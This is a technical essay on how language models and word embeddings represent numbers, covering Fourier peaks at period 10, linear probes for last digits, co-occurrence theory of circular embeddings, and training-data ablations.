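Sort the embeddings of 0 to N − 1 into T groups by their residue modulo T. For T = 10, these are the ten last digits. Let μ_r be the mean embedding of the group with residue r, and μ the mean of all the embeddings. The between-class scatter S_B measures how far the group means lie from μ, and the within-class scatter S_W measures how far individual embeddings lie from the mean of their own group:

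S_B = (1/T) · Σ (μ_r − μ)(μ_r − μ)ᵀ, summed over the T groups

S_W = (1/N) · Σ (e(n) − μ_r)(e(n) − μ_r)ᵀ, summed over all n, with r = n mod T

Both are matrices because embeddings can vary more in some directions than in others. A linear probe works well if, in some directions, the groups are far apart compared with the spread within each group.

The trace of a scatter matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, gives the total variance over all coordinates. Fu and colleagues prove that if N is a multiple of T,

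Tr(S_B) = Φ_T / N

where Φ_T is the total power at period T and its harmonics, that is, at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T − 1)/T. The proof takes four steps.

1. Adding T to n moves a wave of frequency ℓ/T on by exactly ℓ cycles, so the wave has the same value for every number in a group. The Fourier transform at this frequency therefore depends only on the group means, and equals (√N/T) · Σ μ_r · exp(−2πi·ℓr/T).
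2. Apart from a constant factor, this is the Fourier transform of the short list μ_0, …, μ_(T−1). A Fourier transform preserves total squared length, so the power at all T frequencies, including zero, adds up to (N/T) · Σ ‖μ_r‖².
3. The power at frequency zero is N‖μ‖². Subtracting it leaves Φ_T = N · [(1/T) · Σ ‖μ_r‖² − ‖μ‖²].
4. The expression in square brackets is the average squared distance of the group means from μ, which is Tr(S_B).

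The coordinate that marked the multiples of 10 among the numbers 0 to 19 makes a quick check. It has a power of 0.2 at each of the nine harmonic frequencies, so Φ_10 = 1.8 and Φ_10/N = 0.09. The group mean is 1 for last digit 0 and 0 for the others, and the overall mean is 0.1, so the between-class scatter is (0.9² + 9 · 0.1²)/10, which is also 0.09. (A line in the main text of the paper has the identity upside down, as Φ_T = Tr(S_B)/N. The lemma in its appendix is correct.)

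The remaining power, excluding frequency zero, equals the within-class scatter Tr(S_W) when divided by N. The spectrum therefore determines the amount of each kind of scatter, but not its directions.

### Two embeddings with the same spectrum

Whether the last digit can be read off may depend on the directions the embedding uses to represent it. Suppose one model represents each number from 0 to 999 with two coordinates, the last digit and the number of tens, so the embedding of 347 is (7, 34). A second model has only one coordinate, the sum of these two values, so it represents 347 as 41.

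Both models have the same Fourier spectrum, apart from the average. The last digit has power only at period 10 and its harmonics. The number of tens has power only at other frequencies, because its mean is the same for every last digit. Since the two parts share no frequencies, adding them doesn't change the power at any frequency.

A linear probe on the first model can ignore the tens and read the last digit without error. In the second model, 347 shares the sum 41 with 329, 338, 356 and six other numbers. All ten have different last digits, so whichever digit a probe assigns to 41 is right for only one of them. The possible sums run from 0 to 108, so any probe, linear or not, can be right for at most 109 of the thousand numbers, which is 10.9% accuracy or a kappa of 1%. The peak at period 10 is nevertheless about a hundred times as high as the power at neighbouring frequencies.

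This sum is a special case of the counterexample that Fu and colleagues use,

e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋

where ⌊n/T⌋ is the number of whole times T goes into n. For T = 10 and N = 1000, Φ_10 is 8,250 · A², whatever the value of B. The table shows what happens as B grows while A stays at 1.

| B | Power at period 10, relative to neighbouring frequencies | Best accuracy of a linear classifier |
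|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 1,000,000 | 100% |
| 0.1 | about 10,000 | 19.0% |
| 1 | about 100 | 10.9% |
| 10 | about 1 | 10.9% |
| 100 | about 0.01 | 10.9% |

For large B, the limit has a different cause than it does for the sum. Once B exceeds 9A, the embeddings lie along the line in numerical order, and their last digits run from 0 to 9 a hundred times. A linear classifier with ten classes can only divide this line into ten intervals and assign one digit to each. It is right for one number in ten within an interval, and each of the nine boundaries can add at most one more correct answer, so the limit is again 109 correct answers.

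Fu and colleagues choose B > 9A in their proof. With B that large, the power at period 10 stays the same, but the power at neighbouring frequencies grows until the peak has almost gone. At B = 10A the formula reduces to e(n) = A · n, which rises steadily and has no peak. Their proof therefore shows only that a large Φ_10 doesn't guarantee readable digits. Showing the same for a peak requires a smaller B, and the table shows that values around A are enough.

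The example also depends on both terms sharing one coordinate. On their project page, Fu and colleagues describe the terms as lying on independent axes. If so, a probe could ignore the B term, as it can with (7, 34).

### What the condition number adds

Actual embeddings have a thousand or more coordinates, so they fall somewhere between these two extremes. To measure how well the best direction separates the groups, Fu and colleagues use a ratio from Fisher's discriminant analysis, a statistical method from 1936. For each direction, divide the between-class variance by the within-class variance, and take the largest result. Let λ_max and λ_min be the largest and smallest within-class variance in any direction. The best ratio then lies between

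Φ_T / (N · (T − 1) · λ_max) and Φ_T / (N · λ_min)

The upper bound holds because no direction can have more between-class variance than the total, Φ_T/N, or less within-class variance than λ_min. The lower bound holds because the differences between the T group means span at most T − 1 dimensions, so some direction has at least 1/(T − 1) of the total between-class variance, and the within-class variance in that direction is at most λ_max.

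The quotient λ_max/λ_min is the condition number of the within-class scatter. If the scatter is the same in every direction, the condition number is 1, and for T = 10 the two bounds differ by a factor of only 9. With a condition number of 1,000, they differ by a factor of 9,000, so the spectrum barely constrains the ratio.

But digits can be readable even when the condition number is high. In the (7, 34) embedding, the last-digit coordinate has no within-class variance, so the condition number is infinite, yet the digits are perfectly readable. Reading fails when the classes differ mainly along directions in which their members are also widely spread. A high ratio doesn't guarantee that all ten digits can be read, because it describes a single direction, which might only separate even numbers from odd ones.

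### Digits without any power at period 10

The other half of the theorem covers embeddings with Φ_T = 0, whose group means are all equal by the identity. Some linear rules can still classify n mod T above chance on these embeddings, although Fu and colleagues conclude that no linear probe can.

Suppose the numbers 0 to 5 have embeddings −1, 0, −1, 0, 2 and 0. The even numbers (−1, −1 and 2) and the odd numbers (all 0) both have mean 0, so there is no power at period 2. Yet a rule that labels values below −0.5 as even and the rest as odd classifies five of the six numbers correctly.

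A linear probe trained in the usual way does fail when the group means are equal. *LEACE* (2023), which presents a method for removing chosen information from embeddings, contains the correct version of this claim. Training a probe minimizes a loss. Fu and colleagues used logistic regression, for which the loss is convex in the probe's scores. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over a group is at least as large as the loss at the group's average score. Because the scores are linear, the average score is the score of the group mean. If all the group means are equal, a probe that gives every number that score does at least as well, so no linear probe can have a lower loss than the best constant probe. For logistic regression, the best weights are zero, and with groups of equal size the probe performs at chance.

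He, Li and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a study of privacy in medical-image embeddings. They add that the guarantee applies to the data used to equalize the means, but not necessarily to unseen data.

This matters because researchers test probes on numbers they held out of training. Suppose someone fits a logistic probe to five of the six numbers above, tests it on the sixth, and repeats this for each number. Without the 2, the remaining even numbers are both at −1, so the probe learns that even numbers are low and gets the 2 wrong. Without one of the −1s, it learns that even numbers are high and gets the −1 wrong. Without one of the zeros, the group means stay equal, so it predicts the majority class, "even", and gets the zero wrong. All six predictions are wrong, which gives a kappa of −100%. A milder version of this may explain some of the negative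 kappas that Fu and colleagues report, such as −12.8% for n mod 7 in GPT-2-XL.

The guarantee can also fail when the power is small but not zero. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes a probe for two equally common classes that always gives the correct one a probability just above one half, so its accuracy is 100% even though its loss is almost the same as that of guessing. A small Φ_T therefore doesn't limit accuracy. Accuracy depends on the distance between the groups relative to their spread, so groups that lie close together can still be perfectly separated if their spread is small enough.

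A residue can also be readable without a prominent peak. Fu and colleagues do not list period 3 among their peaks, but their probes for n mod 3 reached a kappa of 99.8% in Llama 3 8B and 99.4% in Mamba-2.8B. In an embedding with a thousand coordinates, a few can separate the residues while the others add so much power at every frequency that the peak barely stands out.

### An LSTM with high peaks and unreadable digits

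Fu and colleagues' LSTM has higher Fourier peaks than their Transformer, but digits cannot be read from it. Its best Fisher ratio is about a hundred times smaller than the Transformer's. Cutting the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference, so its depth was not the problem.

Its spectrum resembles that of the frequency list, which suggests that the scatter lies along a single frequency direction. If the embeddings differ mainly along that direction, a number's roundness and its size both shift it along the same line, much as the last digit and the number of tens both contribute to the value 41. The periodic part is strong, but the numbers within each group are also widely spread.

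The digits became partly readable when Fu and colleagues gave the LSTM residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, as in a Transformer. The condition number fell from 8,569 to 1,048, and kappa rose from about zero to 85% for odd versus even and 39% for the last digit. A Transformer trained with the same optimizer, AdamW, reached a last-digit kappa of 72.1%. The lack of residual connections therefore seems to explain much of the original LSTM's failure, and processing text one token at a time doesn't rule out readable digits.

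It's less clear that the lower condition number is the reason. Residual connections change much more than the shape of the scatter, because they also give the embeddings a direct path to the last layer and the training signal a direct path back. Even with a condition number of 1,048, the bounds on the Fisher ratio differ by a factor of more than 9,000. The condition numbers also depend on which dimensions the calculation includes. The embeddings have 1,024 coordinates, but the scatter of a thousand numbers within ten groups can fill at most 990 dimensions, so the smallest variance is zero and the condition number is infinite unless the calculation is restricted to fewer dimensions.

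### Do readable digits help a model learn addition?

When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of their Transformers on addition, the one trained on ordinary text learned faster than the one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers, which had Fourier peaks but not readable digits. This fits the idea that a model can use readable digits for arithmetic, since the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers being added. But ordinary text also contains prices, dates, lists and some calculations, so the first model could learn which numbers are close in size and how numbers in the same passage relate to each other. In the randomized text, numbers did not help predict what came next, so the second model probably learned to ignore them and had to unlearn this for addition. Its layers may therefore have slowed its learning as much as its embeddings did.

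A more direct test would change only the embeddings. *LEACE* gives a method for making group means equal with the smallest possible change to the vectors. By the identity above, applying it to the ten last-digit groups would remove all the power at period 10 and its harmonics. Researchers could do this to the model trained on ordinary text, fine-tune it on addition, and measure how much of the advantage remains.

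### Earlier claims based on spectra

Fu and colleagues criticize earlier work for inferring from Fourier spectra that models had learned modular structure. One of their examples is Zhou and colleagues' paper on GPT-2-XL, which four of them wrote. The mistake was easy to make because, when Fu and colleagues trained a Transformer on ordinary text, its harmonic power and probe accuracy rose together from the start. Someone studying only that model would have had no reason to separate the two.

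Linear probes can read a number's last digit from GPT-2-XL, as its Fourier peaks suggested, but the spectrum alone couldn't have established this. The question is still open for models where the spectrum is the only evidence. GPT-OSS, Llama 4, xLSTM, Kimi-Linear, GloVe and FastText all have the peaks, but they are not among the eight pretrained models whose embeddings Fu and colleagues probed. xLSTM would be particularly interesting to probe because it descends from the LSTM.

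A Fourier peak alone does not make the last digit readable, but this does not affect claims that rest on other methods, such as Levy and Geva's circular probes and Kantamneni and Tegmark's fitted helices. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gave a Llama model additions of numbers up to 199 and trained linear probes to predict the sine and cosine of the sum at each period from the model's hidden states. From around layer 15, the probes fitted well at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. A good fit to both the sine and the cosine at period 10 means that the last digit of the sum can be read from the angle.

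Štefánik and colleagues also report that number representations from different model families are largely interchangeable. This is stronger evidence of a common structure than their finding that eight models share the same 63 strongest frequencies, because embeddings can share every frequency and still differ completely in what a probe can read from them, as (7, 34) and 41 do.

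## How can co-occurrence in text arrange numbers in circles?

A number's frequency can only place it on a line from rare to common, so a ring of digits must have another source, such as the words and numbers that occur near each number. If 347 and 357 appear in similar contexts, training should give them similar vectors. Researchers have worked out mathematically how such similarities arrange the months of the year in a circle. The same mathematics applies to numbers, but it produces a ring of digits only under conditions that are harder to meet.

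### From a table of counts to vectors

The starting point is a co-occurrence matrix, a table with one row and one column per word. Let P_a be the probability that a randomly chosen word is a, and P_ab the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words is a and b. For unrelated words, P_ab equals P_a · P_b. Karkada and colleagues measure the excess over this chance level as

M_ab = (P_ab − P_a·P_b) / (½ · (P_ab + P_a·P_b))

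A pair that occurs together three times as often as expected by chance has a score of 1, a pair at chance level has a score of 0, and all scores lie between −2 and 2. Unless the excess over chance is very large, M_ab is close to the pointwise mutual information, log(P_ab/(P_a·P_b)). PPMI, the older method that Fu and colleagues applied to numbers, uses the same logarithm but sets negative values to zero.

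Two earlier results connect this table to learned vectors. Both concern word2vec, a popular method for learning one vector per word. Levy and Goldberg (2014) found in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that, given enough coordinates, the dot products of these vectors reproduce the pointwise mutual information up to a constant. Karkada, Simon, Bahri and DeWeese (2025) then showed that training word2vec is roughly the same as choosing vectors w_a that minimize the sum of (w_a·w_b − M_ab)² over all pairs of words.

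This second problem has an exact solution. An eigenvector of M is a list φ, with one value per word, that M only rescales, so that Mφ = λφ, where λ is the eigenvalue. Because M is symmetric, its entry for words a and b is a sum of terms λ · φ(a) · φ(b), one for each eigenvector. Vectors with d coordinates can reproduce d of these terms, and the error is smallest when those are the terms with the largest positive eigenvalues. Each coordinate of word a's vector is then √λ · φ(a) for one of these eigenvectors. Rotating all the vectors together changes their coordinates but not the shape they form.

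About half of the eigenvalues for Wikipedia are negative, which is a complication because the dot product of a vector with itself can't be negative. Word2vec learns two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context, so it can use strongly negative terms too. Karkada and colleagues suggest that this is why their theory predicts the relative sizes of the patterns in word vectors well but usually not their absolute scale.

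Language models learn from a different task, so they need a separate argument. Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, calculate how gradient descent moves a token's embedding when its steps are very small. To a first approximation, the embedding of token s moves in the direction

P(s) · Σ P(t follows s) · u(t)

where the sum runs over all tokens t, and u(t) is the output vector that the model uses to score t as the next token. Training therefore pushes two tokens in the same direction if the same tokens tend to follow them. The output vectors, in turn, move towards the embeddings of the tokens that usually come before them. The formula omits the model's own predictions and the effect of attention, so it mostly describes the influence of immediate neighbours. To test it, Yao and Xu trained models with the architecture of Qwen2.5 on parts of a large text collection. Tokens with similar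 successors did tend to have similar embeddings, and the match was best for the most similar pairs.

In this account, two tokens become similar because they share neighbours, even if they never occur together. This makes little difference to the resulting shapes, because if each word's row of M were its embedding, the dot products would be the entries of M², which has the same eigenvectors as M, with its eigenvalues squared.

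### Why the months form a circle

Suppose the excess co-occurrence of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, a property called translation symmetry. January and February then have the same excess co-occurrence as November and December, or December and January. With the months numbered from 0 to 11, M_mn = C(m − n), where C repeats every 12 months and C(d) = C(−d). The matrix M is therefore circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front.

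To find its eigenvectors, apply it to a wave that completes k cycles per year. With d = m − n,

Σ C(m − n) · exp(2πi·kn/12) = [Σ C(d) · exp(−2πi·kd/12)] · exp(2πi·km/12)

where the first sum runs over all n and the second over all d. The bracket doesn't depend on m, so the matrix only rescales the wave, which makes the wave an eigenvector. Since C(d) = C(−d), the sine parts in the bracket cancel, and the eigenvalue is

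λ_k = Σ C(d) · cos(2πkd/12)

A wave with k cycles and one with −k cycles have the same eigenvalue, so the cosine and sine that they combine to form are eigenvectors too. Together they give month m the coordinates

√(λ_k/6) · (cos(2πkm/12), sin(2πkm/12))

for k from 1 to 5. These points lie on a circle. For k = 1 they follow the calendar, with 30 degrees between consecutive months. For k = 2 they go round twice, so January and July coincide.

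C determines which circle is largest. Suppose C(0) = 1 and the excess halves with each month of distance, down to 1/64 for months half a year apart. The eigenvalue is then 1.98 for k = 1, 0.98 for k = 2 and 0.61 for k = 3. A slow wave has a large eigenvalue because months that often occur together are close to each other on it. The months therefore form a ring in calendar order along the two main directions of variation, and the next directions bend this ring into a saddle shape.

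Real text comes close to this ideal. Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences in 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and found that the excess falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between two months. The month vectors form the predicted ring both in word embeddings trained on this text and in the hidden states of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. The use of words such as "ski" and "beach" also varies with the season, which helps preserve the ring even when the researchers remove the co-occurrences between months.

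Yao and Xu provide an artificial example with numbers. They trained small networks to add two numbers from 11 to 20 to a starting number from 101 to 140, with answers above 140 wrapping back to 101. A purely linear network couldn't learn this task, but its output vectors for the 40 answers still formed a ring, with 140 near 101. Counting the inputs explains why. The two added numbers have a total from 22 to 40, so 19 consecutive starting numbers lead to any given answer, and neighbouring answers have 18 of them in common. The overlap depends only on the distance between the answers round the cycle. A ring in a model's vectors can therefore come from the statistics of its training data alone, even if the model has no working method for modular addition. (Networks that do learn cyclic tasks develop sines and cosines for further reasons.)

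### Years and number lines have ends

Years and whole numbers don't wrap around. In a list of years from 1700 to 2020, the first and last years are the farthest apart. How often two years or numbers co-occur may still depend only on the distance between them, but the co-occurrence matrix is no longer circulant, because the first and last items have neighbours on only one side.

Karkada and colleagues solve this case for C(d) = exp(−|d|/σ) on a line from −1 to 1. Once the vectors are centred, the components are still sines and cosines (with a constant subtracted from the cosines), but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. For σ = 1, the first component completes about 0.65 of a cycle along the line, and the second about 1.05. Plotted against each other, they form a horseshoe whose ends don't meet, because the second component has equal values at the two ends but the first has opposite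 values.

In Wikipedia, the years from 1700 to 2020 form this kind of open curve. It has kinks at the two world wars, because those years appear in too many articles to fit the general pattern. A linear probe can also read the year from the vectors by adding up the waves to approximate a straight line, and the approximation improves with more waves. Co-occurrence can therefore account for representations of a number's size as well.

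The year data are the closest thing to a direct measurement of C for written numbers. Karkada and colleagues fit them with a constant and a smooth decay, without the increase for years ten apart that a periodic feature for the last digit would need. Gemma's hidden states are similar for years with the same last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, but the researchers attribute this to Gemma's tokenizer, which splits years into single digits. A model that reads 347 as one token can't get the similarity this way.

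### Symmetries other than a cycle

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to symmetries of any kind. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as all shifts of the calendar by a number of months. The statistics are invariant under a group if applying one of its transformations to both words of a pair never changes the pair's score in M.

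The proof uses the fact that if the statistics are invariant under a transformation, applying it to an eigenvector of M gives an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The eigenvectors therefore come in blocks, and each transformation turns an eigenvector into a combination of eigenvectors from the same block. The smallest possible blocks are the group's irreducible representations, which supply the coordinates of the embeddings. For shifts around a cycle, a block is usually one cosine and one sine of the same frequency. The group determines which blocks are possible, and their eigenvalues, which depend on the text, set the size of the coordinates.

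The researchers analyzed the months of the year using only 17 million words of Wikipedia. The average score for each interval accounted for 87% of the variation among pairs of months. Consecutive months were typically 31 degrees apart on the largest circle, close to the predicted 30, and 66 degrees apart on the second, compared with a predicted 60.

Their new examples are chords and stars. In 371 Bach chorales, the co-occurrence of the 24 major and minor triads stays roughly the same when both chords move up or down by the same interval, or when both are turned upside down. This symmetry accounts for 82% of the variation in the co-occurrence matrix. The theory predicts two interlocking rings, one of major and one of minor chords, and the chord vectors match the main rings with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The chords are ordered by the circle of fifths. Co-occurrence of stars and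 constellations should depend on the angle between them in the sky, which leads to patterns on a sphere. Storan and colleagues found the predicted series of patterns in five of seven large language models.

They point out that the theory covers only families of words whose statistics are at least approximately symmetric, and most words don't belong to such a family. They also note that the theorems are about word embeddings, so applying them to language models rests on the observed resemblance. Both limits matter for numbers, which have several possible symmetries that lead to different shapes.

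### Closeness alone gives no peak at period 10

To see what numbers require, put 0 to 99 on a cycle, with 99 next to 0, so that the ends of the number line don't complicate the calculation. Let d be the distance between two numbers round this cycle, and suppose that their co-occurrence, or the similarity of their contexts, is

C(d) = α · [1 if 10 divides d, otherwise 0] + β · exp(−d/5)

The first term makes numbers with the same last digit similar, and the second makes numbers of similar size similar.

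In this setting, the eigenvalues are also the Fourier power of the embeddings. If the embeddings have enough coordinates for their dot products to equal C, the power at period 100/k is

‖F(k)‖² = (1/100) · Σ C(m − n) · exp(−2πi·k(m − n)/100)

with the sum over all pairs of numbers. Each difference occurs in 100 pairs, so this equals λ_k.

The first term contributes at the distances 0, 10, 20, …, 90, counted one way round. If k is a multiple of 10, the wave has the same value at all ten of these distances, and the contributions add up to 10α. For every other k they cancel. The second term is a geometric series, which adds up to

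β · (1 − q²) / (1 − 2q · cos(2πk/100) + q²), with q = exp(−1/5) ≈ 0.82

apart from a negligible correction for going round the cycle.

| Period | Power from shared last digits | Power from closeness |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 9.1β |
| 50 | 0 | 7.2β |
| 20 | 0 | 2.9β |
| 11.1 | 0 | 1.15β |
| 10 | 10α | 0.95β |
| 9.1 | 0 | 0.81β |
| 5 | 10α | 0.28β |
| 10/3 | 10α | 0.15β |
| 2.5 | 10α | 0.11β |
| 2 | 10α | 0.10β |

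If numbers co-occur more often the closer they are, the resulting spectrum falls smoothly from long periods to short ones, with no peak at period 10. A faster or slower exponential decay changes the slope but doesn't create a peak. Translation symmetry with a smooth decay, which works well for months and years, therefore can't explain the peaks for numbers.

A small similarity between numbers with the same last digit is enough to create them. If α is a tenth of β, the power rises from 0.95β to 1.95β at period 10 and from 0.10β to 1.10β at period 2. The increase is the same at all five periods, but it stands out more at the short ones, where closeness contributes less.

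Each number has some uses that no other number shares. These uses increase only its similarity with itself, C(0), which raises the power equally at every period. The peaks then look smaller but don't disappear.

A linear probe couldn't read the last digit from closeness alone either. If it were trained on every number except 37 and then had to classify 37, the most similar vectors in its training data would be those for 36 and 38, so it would tend to predict 6 or 8. It could easily do worse than chance, which might be another reason for the negative kappas that Fu and colleagues found for n mod 7.

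Kantamneni and Tegmark argue informally that a period of 10 is to be expected because the units digit repeats every ten numbers and features for properties such as evenness are useful for many tasks. This describes the first term of C, but it doesn't explain where α comes from. When each number is a single token, α could only arise if people used numbers with the same last digit in similar ways, or if the model had to predict something that depends on that digit.

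### Ten clusters or a ring?

If β is zero, the embeddings form ten equidistant clusters instead of a ring, however large α is. The dot product of two embeddings is then α when the last digits match and 0 when they don't, so all numbers with the same last digit have the same vector. The ten vectors have length √α and are at right angles to each other, so any two are √(2α) apart, just like the clusters of the imaginary embeddings with one coordinate for each last digit are equally far apart.

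The theory of Storan and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. Shuffling the ten digits in any way leaves these statistics unchanged, so the group contains all 3,628,800 permutations. Apart from a constant, there is only one block here, which has nine dimensions and no special plane within it.

This makes it easy to find a ring that means little. Projecting the ten clusters onto the waves of period 10 puts the digits in a perfect ring in their usual order, but projecting them onto the waves of period 10/3 gives an equally large ring in the order 0, 7, 4, 1, 8, 5, 2, 9, 6, 3. The first ring shows the usual order only because period 10 was chosen for the projection.

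For the digits to form a ring in their usual order, text has to use neighbouring digits more alike than distant ones. Suppose that C also increases by γ whenever the last digits of two numbers are neighbours, with 9 next to 0, however far apart the numbers are. Then 13 is more similar to 64 than to 67. This adds 20γ · cos(36° · h) to the power at period 10/h. For α = 1 and γ = 0.25, the totals without closeness are:

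| Period | Same last digit only | With similar neighbouring digits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 14.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 10/3 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 5.0 |

The plane with the most variation is now at period 10, where the digits form a ring in their usual order. The same change would help explain why Zhou and colleagues list period 10 for GPT-2-XL but not 10/3. However, it makes period 2, which is also on their list, the weakest. Additional similarity among even numbers and among odd numbers would fix this, because it adds power only at period 2.

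Closeness on the number line also contributes indirectly to a ring. Since 13 is next to 14, the average vector of the numbers ending in 3 is slightly closer to that of the numbers ending in 4. Since 19 is next to 20, the average for 9 is likewise slightly closer to that for 0, which closes the ring. In the first table, closeness adds 0.95β at period 10 but only 0.28β at period 5, which favours the usual digit order. But closeness also favours rings at other periods. With β alone, for example, the averages for the twenty residues modulo 20 form a ring too. A ring of averages is therefore evidence about last digits only if the power at period 10 is clearly higher than at nearby periods such as 9.1 and 11.1. To show that neighbouring digits are similar in their own right, this excess must also be larger than the excess at the harmonics.

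The hidden states of GPT-J fit a ring better than ten equidistant clusters, though the evidence isn't conclusive. In the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to them, waves with longer periods are larger, whereas equidistant clusters would make the period-10 and period-5 waves the same size. However, the period-10 wave would also be larger if numbers close in value simply had similar hidden states.

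In another test, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix without any numbers ending in 3, then projected those numbers onto it. If the last digits formed ten unrelated clusters, the fit would contain no information about the direction for 3, so these numbers should land near the centre of the period-10 circle. Instead, they landed roughly where they belonged. In the example given, 93 landed between 89 and 95, but the helix's straight line and period-100 circle, which change slowly, could have placed it there. Plotting the period-10 circle alone would be a better test.

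### Do numbers meet these conditions?

The best evidence is for similarity between nearby numbers. It includes the Wikipedia data on years and Yao and Xu's comparison of the digits 0 to 9 in a collection of text and in the embeddings of Qwen2.5-3B. In both the text and the embeddings, the similarities followed numerical order. Yao and Xu don't report a similarity between 9 and 0, so the digits may form a line rather than a circle. Data on these ten tokens also can't show whether 13 is more like 64 than like 67.

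For the other two terms, the sizes of α and γ in ordinary text are unknown, because neither Fu and colleagues nor Karkada and colleagues report how the co-occurrence of whole numbers in general depends on the difference between them. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the similarity of two numbers in GPT-J rises and falls periodically with their values, but we can't infer from this property of the trained model what the text contributed.

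Indirect evidence suggests that co-occurrence contains information about a number's last digit. Fu and colleagues built number embeddings with PPMI and word2vec, which learn only from co-occurrence, and trained linear probes to predict the last digit from them. Kappa was 27.1% for PPMI and 29.3% for word2vec, equivalent to accuracies of about 34% and 36%. If co-occurrence only decayed smoothly with the distance between numbers, the probes would do no better than chance, so the counts must reflect more than numerical closeness.

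They needn't contain all ten digits, though. If a probe sorts numbers perfectly into m groups of last digits but guesses at random within each group, its accuracy is m/10 and its kappa is (m − 1)/9. Suppose there are four groups, made up of numbers ending in 0, numbers ending in 5, the other even numbers and the other odd numbers. Kappa would then be 33%, more than either method achieved. The results could therefore come entirely from roundness and evenness, without any similarity between neighbouring digits. They could also come from a weak signal about all ten digits. A table of which digits the probe confuses would help distinguish these two explanations.

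Translation symmetry is doubtful for last digits because people round numbers to multiples of 10, which gives 0 a special place that no month has in the calendar. A matrix that treats 0 differently from 3 isn't circulant, and its eigenvectors aren't pure waves. For example, if round numbers mainly occur near other round numbers, C increases only for pairs of multiples of 10, which adds a single coordinate that marks those multiples. That coordinate would produce all five peaks and resemble the spikes that Teplica saw in Distil-GPT2, but it would leave the other nine digits indistinguishable. The number of digits matters too. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found a sharp break at 100 in the direction along which the numbers vary most.

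There is also little direct evidence of a ring in the embeddings of models trained on ordinary text. When Fu and colleagues applied circular probes to embeddings, they used models they had trained only on addition.

Researchers could measure the missing terms without training a model by counting how often each pair of Llama 3's thousand number tokens occurs together, computing M for each pair, and averaging it over all pairs with the same difference. If numbers with the same last digit are similar, the average would spike at differences of 10, 20, 30 and so on. If numbers with neighbouring last digits are similar, the average would also rise at 9, 11, 19, 21 and the other differences next to those spikes. To check that round numbers don't cause the whole effect, the researchers could repeat the count without numbers ending in 0 or 5.

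## Which patterns in text carry the last-digit signal?

A probe on embeddings built only from co-occurrence counts can find a number's last digit far more often than chance, so something in ordinary text must depend on that digit. It could be the words around the number, the other numbers in the passage, or both. To find out, Fu and colleagues trained the same model several times on the same text, removing a different kind of information each time.

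### Taking information away

The researchers used their 300-million-parameter Transformer, which has twelve layers and Llama 3's tokenizer. They trained it for one pass over roughly ten billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational content. They made three kinds of changes.

To separate numbers from words, one experiment left every word in place but replaced the numbers with an unbroken run of number tokens from other documents. In a recipe for 4 people with 250 grams of flour, 4 and 250 might become 12 and 13, taken from a list of exercises. The model can still learn that 13 often follows 12, but not that "grams" often follows 250.

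To separate numbers from each other, the researchers restricted the model's attention and left the text unchanged. They cut each sequence into segments with at most one, two or eight number tokens, and the model could not attend across a cut. Each cut fell halfway through the text between two numbers. Blocking attention only between the number tokens would not have been enough, because the hidden states of the words in between can carry information about an earlier number.

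Finally, they shortened the context by cutting the usual sequences of 1,024 tokens into separate windows of 2, 4, 8 or 64 tokens.

The table shows how well a linear probe could then predict the last digit from the embeddings. It includes results for PPMI and word2vec, which the researchers applied to the same ten billion tokens.

| Training | Kappa for n mod 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4% | 86.9% |
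| At most eight numbers per segment | 77.2% | 79.5% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% | 74.8% |
| At most two numbers per segment | 53.0% | 57.7% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7% | 56.5% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| One number per segment | 45.0% | 50.5% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% | 46.5% |
| word2vec | 29.3% | 36.4% |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8% | 35.9% |
| PPMI | 27.1% | 34.4% |

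The Fourier peaks survived every one of these changes, as they did when random draws replaced the numbers and kappa fell to zero.

### Words and other numbers both matter

After the swap, the words are unrelated to the numbers, so the remaining 28.8% must come from the order of the numbers. With one number per segment, there are no other numbers to learn from, so the 45.0% must come from words. Words and numbers therefore each carry information about the last digit, and words alone carry more.

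These figures aren't shares of the original 85.4%, though, because kappa isn't additive and some information requires words and numbers together. In "half of 50 is 25", for example, the 25 follows from both "half" and 50, and both changes destroy such combinations.

Both changes also break up longer numbers. Llama 3 splits 1994 into "199" and "4", and allowing only one number token per segment puts a cut between them. Swapping can move the two pieces several words apart. Some of the apparent effect of other numbers may therefore come from other pieces of the same number.

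Isolating numbers also shortens the context. In a passage full of figures, a segment with one number may contain only a few words. The rise from 45.0% to 77.2% as segments grow from one number to eight therefore reflects more words as well as more numbers. A useful control would cut the text at random positions into segments of the same lengths. If kappa stayed well above its value for isolated numbers, the loss of other numbers would explain the difference.

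The context windows have the same problem in reverse, because a longer window adds more words but is also more likely to include a second number. The shortest windows have another disadvantage if the model predicts only within a window, as it would with separate short documents. A two-token window then allows just one prediction, so this model would have made about half as many predictions as the original. It still reached 40.6%, not far below the 45.0% for isolated numbers with more text around them. Much of the information in words must therefore be right next to the number.

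This makes the low scores of PPMI and word2vec surprising, since they normally count words over a wider neighbourhood. One likely reason is that they ignore word order. The Transformer can learn separately what comes before and after a number, while the older methods usually treat both the same way. But the older methods also learn differently from the Transformer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of word order.

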